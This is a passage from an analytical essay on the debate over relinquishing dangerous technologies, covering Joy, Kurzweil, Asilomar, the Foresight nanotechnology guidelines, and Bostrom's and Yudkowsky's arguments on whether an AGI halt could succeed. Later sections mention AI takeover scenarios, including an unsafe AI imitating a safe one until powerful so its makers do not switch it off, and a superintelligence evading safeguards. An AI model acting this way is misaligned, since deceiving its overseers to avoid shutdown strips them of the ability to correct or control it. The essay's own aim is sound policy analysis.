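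His two examples, both from nanotechnology, were a ban on building anything that could copy itself in the natural environment and a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Living cells cannot work this way, because every cell contains its own instructions.

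Kurzweil's proposal is much closer than Joy's to what the biologists did in 1974, when they named two types of experiment and left the rest alone. Joy might have questioned how far apart he and Kurzweil were, since he had written of limiting "certain" kinds of knowledge without listing them, and Kurzweil himself said that they both wanted technology to progress and disagreed only about the granularity. But restricting knowledge differs from restricting designs. Engineers who know how to build a safe replicator probably know most of what they would need to build a dangerous one, so a ban on designs depends on their good faith in a way that a ban on the research would not.

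Kurzweil's main objection to broad bans was that they would push work underground, where no ethics or regulation would restrain it and terrorists might monopolize the expertise. This is hard to reconcile with his account of where progress comes from. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of Congress that tens of thousands of projects were pushing technology forward, each in small steps that paid for themselves. If that is right, a ban that closed those projects would also deprive an underground laboratory of suppliers, trained staff and most of its new ideas. Underground work might continue, but it would be slow. His objection is strongest where the basic discoveries are already public and the equipment is cheap, as he thought they were in biology. It is weaker for nanotechnology, where the dangerous machines were,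 by his own estimate, still decades away.

### Are computer viruses a reassuring example?

Joy had argued that defences could not work, so Kurzweil also had to explain why they would. He took "a small measure of comfort" from how people had dealt with computer viruses. When these self-copying programs first appeared, people feared that they would eventually destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with something like an immune system, and in 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He replied to the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone by saying that this strengthened his case. He argued that people release them more freely because they are mostly harmless, and that society does not try very hard to stop them but would try much harder against something lethal.

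In his testimony he added that Joy frightened people by describing future dangers as if they were released on "today's unprepared world". He expected defences to improve too. He thought the defence against computer viruses had worked because responsible programmers had free access to the knowledge they needed, and that restricting this knowledge would have helped the attackers.

Joy had told Walker that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Antivirus software does not stop every attack and has never had to, because the network survives while programmers study each new virus that has done some damage. A nanotechnological replicator might be different, as Kurzweil's own calculation shows. Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, assumed that living things contain about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a "nanobot", a robot the size of a molecule, would need about 10⁶. One nanobot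 would then have to double about 130 times to consume all life (Kurzweil gives 113). At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take less than four hours, although he thought the destruction would need weeks to circle the globe because nanobots move slowly.

Kurzweil then described a worse case, in which an attacker lets the nanobots spread quietly for several weeks, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and then sets them all to multiply where they are. The second phase would need only about 50 doublings, or roughly 90 minutes. Nobody could design a defence in that time, so Kurzweil concluded that one would have to be in place beforehand. This removes most of the reassurance in the comparison with computer viruses, because nobody built those defences in advance. In 2003 he had also called it premature to develop specific defences against nanotechnology, since nobody knew what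 they would be defending against.

Joy had also objected that a nanotechnological immune system might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. Kurzweil answered that people do get autoimmune diseases, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system. This is a fair but incomplete answer. In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, a lecture published as Kurzweil (2006), he acknowledged that filling the world with self-copying defenders would look exactly like the first phase of the stealth attack.

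### Brown and Duguid: what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research centre PARC, and Paul Duguid, his co-author on a book about the social side of information technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision in his forecasting. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that he projected each technology forward in a straight line and ignored the governments, courts, companies, protesters and customers who would change how it developed.

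They gave examples of technologies that had fallen short of expectations. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that families would soon heat their homes with uranium-235 and travel in their own nuclear rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100 by then. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years European regulators had obstructed it, farmers had pulled up crops, and one company faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars over a modified maize that had earned it less than $1 million in licensing.

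The prospect of self-replication did not change Brown and Duguid's minds. Thomas Malthus had feared human self-replication, and by his reasoning the population should have grown 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. Replicators of any kind depend on their surroundings. Brown and Duguid expected the first artificial replicators to be feeble and able to survive only in special conditions, which people could control.

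They also took an encouraging lesson from nuclear history, where More had found only failure. The atomic age had forced countries to invent institutions such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They thought Joy's technologies called for the same inventiveness.

Joy could reply that protesters stopped modified food because they knew which companies sold it and shoppers could refuse to buy it. An escaped replicator would spread without customers, and a boycott takes months to organise. He could also object that Brown and Duguid made his remedy sound weaker than it was by presenting it as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, when he had also asked for inspections on an unprecedented scale.

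Brown and Duguid were right that Joy's essay says too little about institutions. But their argument that society will probably respond is no reason to reject relinquishment, which is itself a social response. They did not object to delay where speed was part of the problem, and they even expected warnings like Joy's to prompt people to act in ways that would help prove the warnings wrong.

### Dertouzos: nobody can tell in advance

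Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anybody could judge beforehand which technologies to forgo, as Joy wanted to do. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he pointed out that engineers had built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, so that research contractors could share expensive computers, but it succeeded because it let people share information. Radar was a weapon of war that became a foundation of air travel. He thought even hindsight did not settle such questions, since people still could not say whether cars had been good for society on balance.

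The best answer to Joy came from Kurzweil, who wrote to the magazine to object. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, the two men agreed that Joy's remedy was wrong but on little else. Kurzweil argued that people can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a self-replicating pathogen without foreseeing every use of the technology. Most of Dertouzos's examples are about uses that nobody expected, and they do not show that people are unable to recognise a hazard. If consequences were unknowable, nobody could say that going ahead was safe either.

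Asilomar is a useful test here, although neither man mentioned it. Biologists made a judgment in advance that turned out to be too cautious, but they could correct it by relaxing the rules as they learned more. People who doubt their own foresight can therefore restrict something provisionally, rather than choose between a permanent ban and no limits at all.

In his rejoinder, Dertouzos compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or cut off a head. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses depends on the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through the ages. Joy could accept this and still worry, because even if only one person in a million is murderous, that person could kill far more people with a plague than with an axe. In a remark that the Foresight Institute circulated at the time, Joy said that states had long been able to destroy civilisation but that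 giving individuals this power was unprecedented.

### How Asilomar entered the debate

Eric Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for nanotechnology, including its dangers. In February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, the institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, near the Asilomar conference centre, to draft safety guidelines for the field. Those involved were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when the essay came out. According to Jacobstein, who revised the guidelines several times, the institute invited Joy to discuss them in May 2000. Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, an idea he was still promoting in 2006.

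The guidelines dealt mainly with self-replication. The versions that Kurzweil described to Congress and that the Foresight Institute issued in 2004 included these rules:

- Replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- They should need something that people have to supply, such as an unusual material, a source of energy or a set of instructions.
- Designers should encode the instructions so that any copying error destroys them, which would prevent the machines from evolving.
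- Developers should be able to trace every replicating system.
- Only developers who accept the guidelines should receive the ability to build such systems, where this is possible.

Jacobstein presented the NIH rules on recombinant DNA, which grew out of Asilomar, as a "Successful Precedent". He acknowledged that nanomachines would differ from living things as much as a 747 differs from a sparrow, but he thought the rules showed that scientists could prepare in advance. Privately funded researchers had kept submitting their plans for review even though they did not have to. NIH later relaxed the rules, but Jacobstein thought they had served their purpose.

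Joy's opponents could comfortably cite Asilomar because it ended with rules that let most research go ahead. Joy's supporters could reply that it began with a halt, and that NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money. The nanotechnologists had no halt and no comparable way to enforce their guidelines. In 2004 the institute turned the guidelines into scorecards on which professionals, companies and regulators would grade themselves from 0 to 5, and it left inspections and penalties to future versions. Asilomar's own success is also hard to judge. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so the lack of accidents may be weak evidence that the rules worked.

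The Foresight Institute argued against a ban because even one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. The point is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines, which the same 0.01% would also ignore. The institute proposed developing monitoring and countermeasures alongside the rules. Its case therefore depends on whether such defences would work, the question Joy and Kurzweil had left unresolved.

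### Accident and malice

In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that the Asilomar guidelines had worked well "for over a quarter of a century", but that they would not restrict a bioterrorist, who has no reason to follow them.

Asilomar's containment measures guard against accidents. They work because the people using them want the organism to stay inside. Someone who wants it to get out can choose a hardier strain, and the conference never tried to solve the problem of deliberate release.

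Kurzweil went through the nanotechnology guidelines in the same way. He expected them to prevent accidental releases, but a determined opponent could get around each one. The broadcast architecture, for example, relies on machines that do not pass their replication instructions to the copies they make. Designers might give each machine too little memory to hold the full instructions, but an attacker could add more. They might also encrypt the instructions, but people had already broken the protection on music files.

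Kurzweil said in his lecture that he did not think the main danger came from accidents, because making something deadly on a massive scale takes very careful engineering, as an atomic bomb does. On that view, the Asilomar model, which guards against accidents, addresses the smaller part of the problem. Still, he wrote in 2006 that well-defined, temporary moratoriums like the biologists' might be necessary from time to time, though probably not for nanotechnology.

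Joy could accept all of this and use it as an argument against guidelines, since terrorists cannot copy a weapon that nobody has created. Kurzweil answered that it was already too late in biology, because the tools were in ordinary college laboratories. This is a strong reply for biology, but it does not answer Joy's argument about technologies that nobody had yet invented.

### Lewis: a technology that did not exist yet

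James Lewis, whose firm maintained the Foresight Institute's website, made the most careful comparison between Asilomar and nanotechnology. In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis (2009) argued that the two situations were very different. In 1975 recombinant DNA already existed, and a pause was holding up biologists who wanted to use it until they could show that they could work safely. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away, most scientists doubted it, and nobody's research was waiting for rules on containing replicators.

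Lewis also credited Asilomar's success to its narrow agenda. The organisers dealt only with how to contain the organisms, a question science could in principle answer. They left out biological warfare, gene therapy, patents and the effects of modified food. Decades later, people were still arguing about most of those issues. He thought opening the meeting to such questions might have badly delayed the research. But the narrow agenda also meant that Asilomar gave no guidance on how to settle wider social questions before a technology arrives.

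He therefore thought the better parallel to the 1975 Asilomar conference was the safety of nanomaterials, such as the tiny particles already sold in commercial products. He dismissed gray goo as a red herring because small factories could make things more efficiently without free-living replicators. He also discussed a proposal by the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt for a treaty organisation with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicators. Her plan closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, although that authority would have controlled an existing material, uranium.

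The term "existing technology" needs qualifying, because the biologists acted after the splicing technique existed but before anyone had done the experiment that worried them most. Lewis expected serious discussion of nanotechnology to wait until people agreed that it was at least very likely to arrive soon. By then it might be too late if, as Joy feared, the breakthrough came suddenly. If the first working version of a technology is already the dangerous one, researchers have no time to hold a meeting like Asilomar between the invention and the danger.

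### How much of this was about AI?

The Foresight guidelines covered only nanotechnology, and Lewis mentioned artificial general intelligence mainly as a threat to jobs. The other critics all discussed intelligent machines, but two of their replies depended on doubting that such machines were coming.

Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, collectively chose zero. Dertouzos, whose column addressed AI more directly than anyone else's response, saw no critical technologies on the horizon that would make computers intelligent. He thought people should wait to find out whether the dangers had "more than our imagination"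 behind them.

These doubts are less convincing now that AI systems converse fluently, write software and prove new theorems. Brown and Duguid's general point about institutions does not depend on them, but much of Dertouzos's case does. He acknowledged, however, that nobody knew whether machine intelligence would arrive, and he wanted people to be ready to stop when danger was imminent, so by his own standard the arrival of capable machines is a reason to reconsider whether to stop.

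More took AI seriously. He considered genetic engineering a minor danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he thought nobody could prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence. He advised merging with it, so that people and machines would never become two opposing sides, and developing measures against "rogue AIs". Apart from the nuclear comparison, he gave little reason to think that AI in particular was unstoppable.

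Kurzweil never worked out how fine-grained relinquishment would apply to AI. He didn't name an AI design that researchers should give up, although he had done so for nanotechnology. In 2006 he wrote that all his safeguards, from guidelines to defensive technology, would be inadequate against hostile AI at or above human level, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. In his lecture, he said that nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses and intelligent machines could protect them from nanotechnology, but he could think of nothing that would protect them from machines more intelligent than themselves.

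The distinction between accident and malice does not help much either, since an AI might do harm that nobody intended without anything escaping from a laboratory. Kurzweil's remaining hope was that AI would develop within human society and absorb its values, so he thought people should practise tolerance and openness now. He admitted that this was vague and not foolproof. Joy could fairly have replied that Kurzweil had rejected relinquishment for AI without an alternative he himself considered adequate.

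## How did AI-risk writers argue that AI could not be halted in the same way?

The AI-risk writers gave more reasons than More or Kurzweil had for thinking that nobody could stop AI in particular. They argued that a halt would have to cover everybody, because one group that ignored it might cause a catastrophe. They also argued that governments could not enforce a ban by controlling a rare material, because AI needed none. For historical comparisons, they usually turned to nuclear weapons and hardly mentioned Asilomar.

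### Bostrom: no ban would be watertight

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, had discussed these dangers with Joy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He ranked the sudden disasters by rough probability, placing deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his example, somebody asks a machine far more intelligent than people to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

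Bostrom thought it "probably impossible" to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world had many independent powers and limited surveillance, so some developers would evade a ban, at least where the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. Some bans can work despite violations. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few companies go on making chemicals that destroy it. But a single violation could be terminal if it released a nanobot that copies itself in the wild.

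He used the nuclear precedent when discussing nanotechnology and, like Joy, argued that nanotechnology needs no rare materials or large plants. He did not make the same comparison for AI, but his general rule covers AI if AI also needs neither.

He also doubted that a treaty among most countries would be enough, because less scrupulous governments might keep developing AI. Paying them to join might not work, since each could hold out for a larger payment even if all would gain from a universal agreement.

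Although Bostrom had called nanotechnology hard to regulate, he thought a determined group of powerful states could limit it temporarily. If a laboratory built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler years before there were defences against dangerous replicators, he wanted a coalition of states to restrict the uses of assemblers for a time and monitor everyone who had them. If a country refused to join, he thought the coalition should apply pressure and, as a last resort, force, including a pre-emptive attack. He also argued that governments should not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

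Bostrom proposed nothing of the kind for AI, partly because he did not want to delay it. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help with other risks, above all nanotechnology. His definition of existential risk also weighed against relinquishment, because it included a permanent end to technological progress, which would keep humanity from ever reaching its potential. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A reader can therefore accept his prediction that bans would fail without sharing his preference for early superintelligence.

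### Yudkowsky's three kinds of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, wrote the fullest early treatment of the subject, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In an August 2006 draft, he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky, 2006). Bostrom and Cirkovic published the finished chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

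The chapter is mostly about what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are reliably benevolent. He sorted strategies for achieving it by how many people would have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to cooperate | Yudkowsky's verdict | What would make it work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, because one defector or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results | Unworkable | Nothing he could see |
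| Majoritarian | Most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations | Sometimes workable, given decades of effort and some luck | The first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones |
| Local | One group with enough will, talent and money for a specific task | Usually the most plausible | A single project succeeds in building a Friendly AI, and that AI can help hold off or prevent hostile ones |

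Yudkowsky applied the same scheme to the pace of technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, because one well-funded group can do it. Slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy and difficult. Halting or relinquishing a technology "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". He advised people to ask how much they could realistically accelerate or delay a technology, rather than whether to develop it. Later summaries of his position can easily miss that he left room for delay.

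He preferred local strategies because he thought raising $100 million, though hard, was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. The comparison is not quite fair, because the money would only pay for an attempt at Friendly AI, which he considered extremely difficult technically, while the political change would itself achieve the other strategy's goal. He also wrote that global political change was "not impossible".

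### Why one defector might be enough

A halt needs to be unanimous only if a single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Societies have usually been able to tolerate a few rule-breakers because the damage they could do was limited. If the damage from powerful AI were also limited, ordinary law might be enough. Yudkowsky imagined legislation that made researchers report how they planned to keep their systems friendly, or penalised them for any damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but most AIs might be safe. He thought that whether the damage would be limited depended on the nature of intelligence, and that policy could not change this.

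He expected AI to be different because of what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. An AI that can improve its own program becomes better at many things, including improving its program, so each gain may lead to another.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a squash court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The physicists had added layers of graphite and uranium slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed at once when *k* passed 1. At a *k* of 1.0006, the intensity of the radiation doubled every two minutes. This was manageable only because a small share of the neutrons came out several seconds late. Without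 those neutrons, the intensity would have doubled about every tenth of a second.

He suggested that AI might have a similar threshold. If each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 others, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total and then the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 others, the process has no natural end. The two numbers are so close that researchers might cross the threshold without expecting anything unusual.

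The first AI past such a threshold might then settle the outcome for everybody. A hostile one could destroy humanity, and a friendly one could stop hostile ones from emerging. Yudkowsky called this the first-mover effect. It would make the good behaviour of most projects almost irrelevant.

The reactor analogy illustrates what would follow if self-improvement behaved like a chain reaction, but it is not evidence that self-improvement does. In a reactor, *k* stays nearly constant from one generation of neutrons to the next, while an AI might use up the easy improvements and find each new one harder. Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect a jump, such as the abrupt rise of human technology after millions of years of gradual evolution, but he acknowledged that he could not calculate whether one would happen. His claim that a halt must be unanimous therefore depends on his case for a sudden jump.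 If progress beyond human level is gradual, others may have time to notice and respond to someone who breaks the halt.

Yudkowsky's scheme also fails to distinguish universal agreement from universal compliance. A halt may need everyone to comply without needing everyone to agree. A parliamentary majority can pass a law that police then enforce on the minority. Bostrom's coalition against uncontrolled assemblers would work in the same way, with a group of strong states forcing the rest to comply. Such a halt would use a majoritarian strategy to get unanimous compliance. Yudkowsky could reply that the enforcement would have to be perfect, and for a permanent ban he would be right. A ten-year halt is less demanding, because it succeeds if nobody finishes a dangerous AI within ten years, even if somebody starts one.

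### A hundred groups and one ban

Yudkowsky did not put numbers on the difficulty of unanimity, but a simple calculation shows why it worried him. Suppose that 100 groups are capable of building a dangerous AI and that each keeps a ban with a probability of 0.99. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them keep it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If 100 groups each independently keep a ban with a probability of 0.99, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks it. For a 90% chance of full compliance, each group would have to keep the ban with a probability of about 0.999. If 0.99 is the probability for a single year, the chance that all 100 groups comply for ten years is less than one in 20,000.

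The 37% figure assumes that the groups act independently, but real groups watch one another, read the same evidence and answer to some of the same governments. If all 100 followed one common decision, such as an order from a government that controlled them, there would be a 99% chance that they all complied. However, the restraint of the others might make cheating more tempting, since a lone defector would have no competitors. If exactly one group always cheated, a different one each time, every group would still be 99% reliable but the ban would always fail. The same individual reliability is therefore compatible with any chance of success from 0 to 99%.

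Policy can also change the other two inputs. If high costs or controls on equipment reduced the number of capable groups from 100 to 10, the chance of full compliance would rise to about 90%. Inspections and penalties could make each group more reliable. The calculation also omits what happens after a breach. A group that breaks the ban still has to succeed, perhaps in secret and without suppliers, before anyone stops it. If only one breach in ten succeeded, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would again be about 90%.

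A ban would still be difficult, but an argument about unanimity should address how many capable groups there are and how well they can monitor one another. Yudkowsky estimated neither. One of his scenarios assumed that AI projects would be sparse, so the leader could get far ahead before anyone else reached the threshold. Having few projects would also make a halt easier to police.

### Plutonium, wristwatches and dishwashers

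Yudkowsky drew on the nuclear precedent most clearly when he considered whether governments might regulate supercomputers. He said he would not rely on this to prevent AI, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Unlike plutonium and enriched uranium, he wrote, the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, including in wristwatches, mobile phones and dishwashers. In his account, dangerous AI required no large, visible installation such as a centrifuge plant, only the knowledge that was still missing.

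Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that small masses of enriched uranium had powered cars and ships throughout the world before the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Once the idea spread, anyone could have collected the material and used it. Joy had the same fear of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," but Yudkowsky applied it to AI specifically and drew the opposite conclusion about relinquishment.

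He conceded one exception, which has become more important since: he could imagine regulations that effectively controlled a small set of extremely expensive computers. He did not think this would matter much, because he expected the decisive advance to come from understanding and believed a group that understood enough would not need the largest machines.

Another part of the chapter is hard to reconcile with this. Yudkowsky argued there that the more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand in order to build an AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, with no understanding. More computing power therefore makes it easier to build AI by brute force but no easier to build AI that is friendly, and he counted any technology that increased computing power as a net negative. By this reasoning,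 one argument for limits on hardware was that they would have raised the level of understanding builders needed and given safety research more time.

Yet Yudkowsky would neither argue for such limits nor put much effort into opposing them. He thought the benefits were doubtful and expected the entire AI community to fight them "tooth and nail". He also repeated what he called the standard reply to regulatory proposals, that if powerful computers are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. His political forecast may have been right for 2008, but it is a different kind of objection from the claim that the materials are everywhere. Opposition can weaken as a danger becomes clearer, and a government can count the machines in a data centre even if dishwashers also contain computers.

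Yudkowsky's chapter mentions Asilomar once. He observed that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", did not mention safety, and that it was written before Asilomar, thalidomide, Chernobyl and 11 September. He thought that anyone proposing AI for the first time today would have to explain how they would manage the risks. He cited Asilomar as a sign of changed attitudes to technology, but did not discuss the biologists' pause or ask whether AI researchers could copy it.

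### The Singularity Institute's answer to Joy

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's work, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) named Joy as an example of commentators who wanted to regulate and restrict technologies such as AI worldwide. They argued that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI offered competitive advantages and, if well designed, could help to cure diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The institute therefore put most of its effort into Friendly AI.

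Unlike Yudkowsky's argument about dishwashers, this one depends on motives rather than means. It holds that governments and companies would want AI too much to keep a treaty, whether or not inspectors could find the computers. The paper cites neither Asilomar nor nuclear arms control in support. The nuclear case would have been a useful test. Nuclear weapons also give a country a large advantage over its rivals, and reactors have civilian benefits, yet most governments have joined a treaty that forbids them from having the weapons.

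Elsewhere Yudkowsky and colleagues listed ideas that would bear on a halt, although they did not connect them with one:

- AI was mainly a software problem, and by the time somebody solved it there might be plenty of spare hardware on which to run many fast copies.
- Easy improvements might run out, which would slow an intelligence explosion, but several factors suggested that the explosion would still be fast.
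- An unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it became powerful, because its makers would otherwise switch it off.
- An arms race might go to the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed.

They still wanted research into methods for international cooperation, and cited Shulman's work on arms control. "Difficult to enforce" is also a weaker claim than "impossible", the word Yudkowsky had used two years earlier. In so short a document the difference may be only tone, but a treaty that is difficult to enforce may still be worth having.

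### A ban as one option among many

The institute, by then called MIRI, published a survey of proposed responses, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013). It divided the proposals into actions by society, external limits on what an AGI could do, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. The societal proposals ranged from ignoring the issue to regulating AGI to banning it altogether. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that many proposals in the literature had serious problems or would be of limited use.

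The survey places a ban at the far end of a range, with regulation partway along, so the options differ by degree. For Yudkowsky, a halt differed in kind from a delay, because a halt needed unanimity and a delay needed only a majority. A licence for large projects, a limit on computing power and a temporary moratorium all restrain AI without banning it completely and permanently, so an argument that defeats a complete and permanent ban does not necessarily defeat them.

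### The argument in premises

Put together, these writings suggest an argument about precedents that runs as follows:

1. Past attempts to restrain dangerous technologies worked because of three conditions. There was a clear hazard, a danger specific and near enough for the people doing the work to accept it as real. There were identifiable experts, a known and limited group whose agreement was enough to stop or govern the work. And there was a material chokepoint, a scarce physical input whose control controlled the technology.
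2. AGI has none of these.
3. Therefore an attempt to restrain AGI would fail.

None of the texts from 2002, 2008 and 2010 contains this whole argument. Readers have to piece it together from remarks that often served other purposes.

| Condition | Bostrom, 2002 | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hazard | The first demonstration of a danger may be fatal (about nanotechnology) | There are no statistics to consult, there may be little warning, and AI researchers do not see a problem | Unsafe AIs may look safe at first, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive |
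| Identifiable experts | Not discussed; the worry is about many independent states | Not discussed directly; the field has little consensus and would fight controls | Not discussed |
| Material chokepoint | Absent for nanotechnology, by contrast with nuclear weapons | Absent for AI, by contrast with nuclear weapons | Only implied, in the claim that software is the bottleneck |

These writers argued explicitly from a precedent only when they said that AI has no material chokepoint. They wrote a good deal about how unclear the hazard was, but mostly to argue that safety research should begin early, not that a halt would fail. The part about experts is the weakest because nobody compared the AI field with the small circle of molecular biologists whom Berg could invite to one conference centre, though the size of the field is the most obvious difference between AI and the Asilomar case.

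The argument also depends on how one reads the first premise. If it means that restraint needs all three conditions, neither precedent fits. The biologists had no scarce material to guard once the two-enzyme method arrived, and they described their hazard as potential. The nuclear physicists could not bind the governments that employed them. If it means that restraint needs at least one of the conditions, both precedents fit, but the argument is easier to refute because AGI would have to lack all three. A single chokepoint, or a small enough group of capable laboratories, would put the conclusion in doubt.

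Even on this second reading, two cases cannot show that restraint never works any other way. These texts also rely heavily on claims that the three conditions leave out, namely that AI would be enormously profitable, that rivals would compete for it, and that one failure might be final. Someone who accepts those claims could expect a halt to fail even if AI posed a clear hazard and required a scarce material. There is much less reason to insist on a perfect ban if no single failure could be final.

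### Impossible, unlikely or harmful

Writers on this subject often move between arguing that a halt is impossible, that it is unlikely, and that it would leave the field to the least careful developers, although these conclusions need different support.

The claim that a halt is impossible is the hardest to establish. Bostrom thought it "probably impossible" to prevent a profitable technology from ever being developed, and Yudkowsky used "impossible" for a strategy that every capable group must follow. Both arguments are strongest against a permanent worldwide ban and much weaker against a moratorium of a few years or a halt on one class of system, the kind of restraint the biologists adopted in 1974. Proving such a limited halt impossible would require showing that no realistic combination of incentives and enforcement could produce it, and neither man attempted this.

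The claim that a halt is unlikely is easier to defend, and the 2010 paper comes close to making it, but it does not settle what people should do. A one-in-twenty chance of a successful halt might be worth pursuing if the attempt took few resources and the alternatives were not much better. Yudkowsky recommended a plan that he thought extremely difficult, so he cannot have objected to a halt only because it was unlikely to succeed. He needed to show that effort spent on Friendly AI would reduce the risk more than the same effort spent on a halt. He came closest to showing this in his remark about what each strategy would require.

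More objected to Joy that a partial halt would favour the careless, and Yudkowsky made a similar point in his remark about outlaws. The 2010 warning about arms races is related, but it concerns what happens when everybody competes, which could equally be a reason to seek a halt.

Whether a partial halt does this harm depends partly on how it comes about. A voluntary pledge is likely to attract careful groups and leave out careless ones, whereas a control on equipment, if it works, restrains both. It also depends on whether the careful groups would have made progress on safety had they continued. Yudkowsky believed that somebody had to solve Friendly AI before anyone built AI to a lower standard, so he would have regretted seeing a group withdraw when it was close to a solution. But he also thought that the field had barely noticed the problem. A group that does not know how to make its system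 safe offers little protection by finishing first, even if it intends to be careful.

The conclusions also conflict. If a halt can never begin, it cannot drive careful developers out of the field. If the worry is that only some groups would stop, a stronger agreement might be the remedy, but the claim that a halt is impossible rules one out.

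## Was the danger from AI too unclear to stop work for?

A danger can be clear in one way and obscure in another. In 1974 biologists could describe how a particular experiment might spread cancer, but not how likely that was. After August 1945 everybody knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but nobody knew whether there would be a nuclear war. The claim that AI lacked a clear hazard could therefore mean any of four things:

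- Nobody could describe a specific physical scenario, with the steps that lead from some act to the harm.
- The danger was not near in time, so nobody was about to do the dangerous thing with equipment at hand.
- Informed people did not agree on a probability.
- No accident had happened yet, even a small one.

The AI-risk writers worried that the danger was too unclear to persuade people to accept a halt, but they did not think it was too unclear to justify one. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could look up the yearly odds of an AI catastrophe, as they could for asteroid strikes, or rule one out with a well-tested theory, as physicists could for some imagined disasters. He thought this made AI "more worrisome, not less".

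### Recombinant DNA, the bomb and AGI

| Sense of "clear" | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Atomic bomb, 1939 | Atomic bomb, late 1945 | AGI, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific scenario | Yes | Partly | Yes | An outcome, but few of the steps |
| Near in time | Yes | Unknown, perhaps years | Yes | Unknown, perhaps decades |
| Agreed probability | No | No | Yes for the bomb's effects, no for a war | No |
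| Accident already seen | No | No | Yes, though the harm was deliberate | No |

The biologists feared a specific scenario, in which a gut bacterium carrying tumour genes from SV40 spread from the laboratory to a person. A possibly dangerous hybrid already existed. Grace cites a virus that combined SV40 with an adenovirus, a cause of respiratory disease, and whose keeper was wondering what to do with it. But the biologists did not agree on how likely harm was. David Baltimore told Grace that some people saw next to no risk while others thought it very dangerous to continue unchecked. No accident had occurred, and millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 without apparent harm, which was some evidence against the danger.

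By the spring of 1939, physicists knew that a uranium nucleus could split, releasing energy and neutrons that might split other nuclei. They did not yet know whether this would make a usable bomb. In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein imagined one so heavy that it might have to travel by ship. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235 might be enough. Their figure was too low, but it made the idea of a bomb concrete enough for engineers to plan one.

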